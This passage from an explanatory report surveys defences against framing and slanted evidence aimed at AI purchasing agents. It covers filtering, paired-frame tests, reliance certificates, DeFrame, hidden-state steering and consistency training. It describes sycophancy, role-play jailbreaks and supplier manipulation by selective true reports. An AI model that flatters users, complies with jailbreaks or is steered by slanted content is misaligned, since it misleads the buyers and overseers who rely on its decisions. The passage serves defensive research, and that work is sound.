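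The experiment also used polarisation scores to choose the attacker's most extreme viewpoint, to decide which passages BiasDef removed, and to measure success by how far the score shifted. The attacker and the filter computed their scores from different passages and with different software, so the test isn't fully circular. But a filter that removes whatever is extreme on one dimension will tend to do well on a measure of that dimension. A supplier could slant a debate about safety on another dimension, such as cost, and Wu and Saxena leave disputes with several dimensions to future work. Questions with right answers would provide better evidence, because researchers could count mistakes before and after filtering.

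### False balance

A varied set of documents may not be a fair one. In the earlier example of ten independent reports on a valve, each favourable report doubled the odds that the valve was good and each unfavourable one halved them. If eight are favourable and two are not, the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If an agent reads only two of each for balance, the probability it assigns returns to 50%. This filter misleads the buyer about as badly as a supplier could, also using only true reports.

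BiasDef has a version of this risk. On a question with a well-established answer, the most relevant pages may all lean the same way because the evidence does. The filter may not be able to distinguish a scientific consensus from a coordinated campaign, because it measures only how relevant the passages are and which way they lean.

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, as given in *WETBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text on the site, editors should give each view its due weight rather than equal space, and show how prominent opposing views are. They should also avoid presenting facts as opinions. A rewriting tool that changed "two batches failed" to "some have questioned the valve's reliability" would break that last rule, even though the new wording sounds neutral.

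Due weight is hard to automate because it depends on the reliability of the sources. In the valve example, five reports drawn at random would on average include four favourable ones, giving odds of about 8 to 1, which at least favour the correct conclusion. But this works only if the reports are independent. If the software counted web pages instead, the supplier could gain weight by publishing more pages. Someone has to decide that five pages from one supplier count as one source, and that an accredited laboratory counts for more than an anonymous review.

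People can reasonably disagree about such decisions. *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (2026) found that when human annotators and a language model disagreed about how a news story framed migration, both readings were often plausible. A neutraliser therefore applies a particular idea of neutrality, which may come from Wikipedia's editors, a developer's prompt or, as *Seeing Like an AI* suggests, assumptions the model learned in training.

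One way to test the software is to give it two pages with opposite slants, such as the supplier's and a competitor's, and compare what it removes from each. If it deletes "impressive" from one but leaves "disappointing" in the other, it has added slant. The risk is greater when the operator has a stake in the result. A marketplace that sells its own valves could choose fields in which they do well, and that choice would affect every agent that relied on its listings. If the original pages stayed available, buyers and competing sellers could check what the marketplace had left out.

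## Can the model or its decision procedure be made indifferent to slant?

A developer can also leave the supplier's page as it is and change how the agent reaches its decision. The simplest way is to have software present the same case to the agent in two opposed frames, compare the answers, and pass the case to a person if they differ.

In the earlier set of 200 supplier files, failure wording changed 60 decisions. If the agent reads every file both ways, the results are:

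| Answer to "eight passed" | Answer to "two failed" | Files | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Order | 69 | The agent orders |
| Decline | Decline | 71 | The agent declines |
| Order | Decline | 51 | A person decides |
| Decline | Order | 9 | A person decides |

The supplier gains nothing by choosing one wording over the other, because the agent reads both. The comparison doubles the number of model calls, but the human reviews cost far more. If a call costs 2 cents and a review takes ten minutes, the 200 extra calls cost $4 and the 60 reviews take ten hours. Some of those reviews would have little to do with framing, since a neutral paraphrase changed 24 decisions in the same files. Running each version three times and comparing the majority answers would cost another $16. This would filter out some random disagreement, but not a consistent reaction to any change of wording.

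Putting both numbers in one prompt takes only one call and no reviewer, but it doesn't show which decisions depend on the framing. When the two framings are run separately, matching answers can still be wrong, because both versions of a one-sided page leave out the same failures.

### Certificates for a recommendation

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, extend this comparison to a wider set of changes. By "epistemic warrant" they mean how broadly a recommendation has support. They estimate it with a "reliance certificate", which records whether a model's choice between two options survives four kinds of test. For the question of which of two valves is better for steam pipes, the tests might look like this:

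| Test | Example | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same question again | 10 |
| Same decision, presented differently | The valves in the opposite order, or "Which is worse?" | About 4 |
| Narrower case | High-pressure steam pipes | 8 |
| Wider or related case | All industrial pipes | 8 |

Valence inversion means asking which valve is worse. A model with a stable preference should name the valve it did not recommend. A recommendation gets "No Warrant" if the preference changes even once in the first two rows, "Conditional Warrant" if it fails only in a narrower case, "Basic Warrant" if it fails only in a wider or related case, and "Strong Warrant" if it passes everything. A full certificate takes about 31 calls, including the original question, plus the work of a second model that writes the variations.

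Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 everyday questions without a verifiable answer. GPT-5.6 Sol received No Warrant on 25 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 and Llama-3.1-8B on 81. These counts don't isolate framing, because random variation or the order of the options can also cause a failure. The rule is also strict enough that about 35% of recommendations would fail if each of the 14 or so queries in the first two rows had an independent 3% chance of an odd answer.

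A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for these tests. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4-mini were both asked whether a musician should prefer selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Both reported 100% confidence in their answers, then changed them when asked again.

People tended to agree more on questions where a model earned a stronger certificate, and the link was statistically significant for six of the seven models. In a separate set of 40 questions that experts had sorted into the four categories, the certificates matched the experts' category 30% to 60% of the time. But a model that always repeats the same mistakes, which Vardi and Sedoc call "stubborn", could earn Strong Warrant for everything. They also argue that a reversal may just show that two options are closely matched, so it isn't always a defect. For a purchasing system, No Warrant is therefore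 a reason to examine the decision more closely rather than reject the supplier.

### Letting the model revise its answer

Human review is expensive, so some methods have the model resolve the disagreement itself. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) does this for questions that touch on social stereotypes. In four calls, the model answers the question, rewrites the question in the opposite frame, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revises its first answer.

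They measure the problem with framing disparity:

disparity = bias under positive wording − bias under negative wording.

One of their tests, BBQ, describes two people from different social groups and asks a question that the description doesn't answer, so the right reply is always "unknown". A bias score above zero means that answers follow the stereotype. On questions about disability, Llama-3.2-3B scored −13.3 under positive wording and 28.1 under negative wording, a disparity of −41.4. The average of the two scores is only 7.4, so reporting only the average would hide most of the disparity.

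Across eight models, DeFrame reduced the disparity on BBQ by 92% and the bias by 93%. However, a model that answered "unknown" to everything would score a perfect zero on both measures, so these figures don't show whether the models could still use evidence when they had some. The improvement was smaller on a test of harmful replies to prompts about stereotypes, where Llama-3.1-8B's disparity fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

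Much of DeFrame's benefit may come from simply having the model revise its answer. On the disability questions, Llama-3.1-8B's disparity shrank from 12.3 to 2.1 points when it revised its answer without the guideline or the opposite frame, and to 0.2 with the full method. On gender, the full method only reduced the disparity from 3.9 to 2.5 points. A purchasing system that used DeFrame should keep the first answer on record so the buyer can see whether the revision changed it.

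### Checking for direct support

Comparing two wordings can't detect a conclusion that true reports merely suggest. The Grounded Monitor by Hu and colleagues addresses this problem. GPT-4.1-mini classifies each post by whether it directly establishes the conclusion, makes it plausible with the help of an assumption, counts against it, or is irrelevant. The monitor then sets aside the assumptions and checks whether any directly supporting post remains. If none does and the posts strongly promote the conclusion, the agent receives a warning but still reads every post.

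Suppose the conclusion is that an airport has closed. Posts about delays, crowded terminals and stranded passengers make a closure plausible but don't establish it, while a post quoting an official closure notice would.

Hu and colleagues tested the monitor on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, using posts that their system arranged to make each one believable. A decision counted as correct if the agent accepted a true claim or didn't accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points across four models. When they used fictional names and generated new posts, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points.

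These gains look less impressive given that an agent that never accepted anything would be right on all 158 rumours, for an accuracy of 66%. With fictional names, the monitored models scored 68.3% to 76.8%, and with real names every model scored lower than that. Only the monitored agents could answer "uncertain", so some of the gain may come from that option rather than the warning.

The monitor's main weakness is that it looks for support in one post at a time. It found a directly supporting post for only 38.8% of the true claims, though this was still far more than the 6.3% for rumours. Some conclusions need several pieces of evidence. For example, it takes altitude readings from different times to show that a plane is descending fast. Ten separate test reports can together establish that eight of ten valve batches passed, but the monitor would find no single report that supports this conclusion.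 Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to check each step from the separate reports to the conclusion.

### Changing the model's hidden states

Other defences change the model itself. VALIGN, which Hwang and colleagues developed alongside their FRAGILE benchmark, has three parts:

- The value anchor is a standing instruction to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to decide by core values.
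- Steering pushes the model's hidden state towards a "value direction". The researchers extract this direction by asking the model what values it uses to make decisions and recording its hidden state.
- Projection removes the four directions in which the hidden state varies most when a scenario becomes more or less vivid, or its consequences more or less immediate.

Steering and projection act at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. If h is the hidden state there, w the value direction, α the strength of the push and v₁ to v₄ the framing directions, then

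h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ) vᵢ.

As a simplified example without steering, suppose a hidden state has two numbers and urgent wording moves it from (3, 1) to (3, 4). If the only framing direction is (0, 1), projection turns both states into (3, 0), so later layers receive the same input for both wordings.

The table shows how often framing changed the decision, averaged over all three kinds of framing.

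| Model | No defence | Instruction to be objective | Value instruction alone | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

VALIGN helped all three models, though it helped Mistral only a little. It also reduced flips in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B to 38.2%, less than half the original rate.

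Telling the models to be objective made flips far more frequent. Hwang and colleagues report the same for step-by-step reasoning and for earlier methods of steering hidden states. But two random answers to a two-option question would differ half the time, so flip rates just above 50% suggest that the instruction disrupted the decisions altogether. The researchers note that such prompts often shifted the models' answers to the unframed scenarios too.

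For Qwen, a simple prompt containing a value instruction achieved nearly all of VALIGN's improvement without steering or projection. The instruction's position mattered, because it didn't help Llama or Mistral when it came before or after the scenario instead of among the standing instructions.

Using only part of VALIGN can also be worse than using none of it. When the researchers removed projection, time framing changed 45.6% of Llama's decisions, compared with 30.2% for the unprotected model. A company that uses a model through an ordinary online service usually can't apply the full method, because it has no access to the model's hidden states.

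### Training for consistent answers

Consistency training makes the change permanent by teaching a model to respond the same way to paired prompts. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied it to sycophancy and jailbreaks, which are both related to framing. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in something like a role-play to get the model to comply when it would normally refuse.

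For sycophancy, one prompt in each pair is a plain multiple-choice question and the other adds a cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The researchers compared two ways of training on these pairs. In the output version, the model answers the plain question and then learns to give the same response to the question with the cue. In the activation version, it learns to have the same hidden states for both prompts, over the text that they share at the end. Training minimises the average of

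|h(prompt with cue) − h₀(plain prompt)|²,

where h₀ comes from the model before training.

A preliminary experiment suggested that matching hidden states could work. The researchers copied the hidden states from the plain prompt into the run with the cue, without training the model. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time instead of 49%. Copying them at only one layer raised the rate to 65%.

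Both kinds of training reduced sycophancy about equally well in four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The output version didn't lower accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and slightly raised it in two models. It was also better at preventing jailbreaks. Because each model supplied its own target answers, the researchers didn't have to write correct ones, but the training also can't teach a model anything new. A model that gets the plain question wrong learns to make the same mistake more consistently.

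Framing raises a further difficulty, because neither "eight passed" nor "two failed" is the plain version. A developer who used the model's answer to "eight passed" as the target would train it to respond favourably to both. Its answer to a prompt that states both numbers would be a fairer target.

More recent work extends the method. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes sycophancy and jailbreaking as failures of invariance. Its jailbreak experiment trains a model on 100 harmful requests and tests it on 100 others. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) identifies sensitivity to framing and style as a key problem. It tries matching other parts of the model's computation, such as its attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others. It also covers more kinds of attack, including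 text that leads the model to adopt a persona.

A jailbreak that uses role-play is an easier case than a slanted page, because the role-play should never affect whether the model helps with a harmful request, whereas the way a supplier or an engineer words a report can be evidence.

### Training can also make a model more credulous

In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) used training to try to make a model more sensitive to framing. They built FrameRef, a dataset that restates 191,817 true and false claims in five styles, such as emotional or authoritative ("According to a widely recognized authority…"). They trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether claims were true, but gave false claims in one chosen style only 30% of the usual weight. The model still saw the right labels, and training corrected its mistakes on those claims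 less strongly.

When they chose the authoritative style, the average probability the model assigned to accepting a false authoritative claim rose from 0.569 to 0.622. Its accuracy on such claims rose only from 54% to 55%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the shift. But accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so this model is a poor proxy for one that judges claims well.

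The effect also extended beyond the chosen style. The probability rose by 0.056 for false claims in their original wording, slightly more than the 0.053 for authoritative ones, so in this case the training made the model more credulous in general. The method doesn't give reliable control, because choosing the emotional style made Llama less credulous and a similar intervention had the opposite effect in Mistral-7B.

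Small shifts can still matter for an agent that goes on to read claims similar to those it accepts. De Lima and colleagues simulated a reader that saw similar claims after accepting one. Over 100 claims, the model trained on the authoritative style scored 19.1 points lower than the ordinary model on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. When the next claim was random, the gap was only 4.5 points.

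A supplier can't retrain a buyer's model. But a company that adapts a model for its own use could accidentally make it more susceptible to slant, for example by using training data with few examples of brochure-style false claims being corrected. The company should repeat any framing tests after each round of training.

### Steadiness and evidence

The main objection to these defences is that a model trained to ignore presentation may also ignore evidence. VALIGN's accuracy results support this concern. On medical triage, where the cases have correct answers, VALIGN raised accuracy by 0.2 to 8.2 points compared with the same framed prompts without it. On conflicts between social roles, Qwen improved by up to 16.5 points, but Llama lost 4.9 to 14.3. Under value-laden narration, Mistral lost 18.8 points and fell to 42.1%, worse than guessing between two options.

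Projection could remove relevant information along with slant, because it removes everything that lies along a framing direction, whether it came from dramatic wording or from a real deadline. If a boiler will fail tomorrow without a new valve, the word "immediate" states a fact that should affect the purchase. Consistency training carries a similar risk. Irpan and colleagues tested for sycophancy using prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer, so a model could score well by dismissing every suggestion, including correct ones. The MMLU test would reveal lost knowledge but not this habit.

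A defence should therefore pass a paired test. For two sets of facts, F1 and F2, that call for different decisions, and two presentations, p1 and p2, the agent should satisfy

D(F1, p1) = D(F1, p2) and D(F2, p1) = D(F2, p2), but D(F1, p1) ≠ D(F2, p1).

Suppose that the purchasing agent should order only if at least eight of ten batches passed.

| Facts | Wording p1 | Wording p2 | Right decision |
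|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Eight of the ten passed | Two of the ten failed | Order |
| F2 | Six of the ten passed | Four of the ten failed | Decline |

An agent that always declines never flips when the wording changes, but it gets half of these prompts wrong. An agent that gets both decisions backwards would also satisfy the equations, so the tester should count a case as a success only if all four answers are right. Chun and Elkins came close to this design when they compared a hardship story with a change in the applicant's credit score. A developer should run the test with and without the defence, because a drop in flips is no improvement if the agent also stops distinguishing eight passes from six.

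The changed facts should include some that resemble framing, such as a real deadline, a test by an outside laboratory or a correct suggestion from the user. Otherwise a defence could pass the test by ignoring everything that looks like framing. As in any framing test, the tester should also tell the agent who chose the wording. The test should also let an attacker look for new wordings after the defence is in place. Lim and colleagues warn that adversarial prompts might get around DeFrame.

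To test how an agent handles selective evidence, the tester can add reports that the supplier omitted, with enough failures in them to rule out the valve. An agent that still orders the valve after reading them has failed, even if its decision stays the same when the wording changes.
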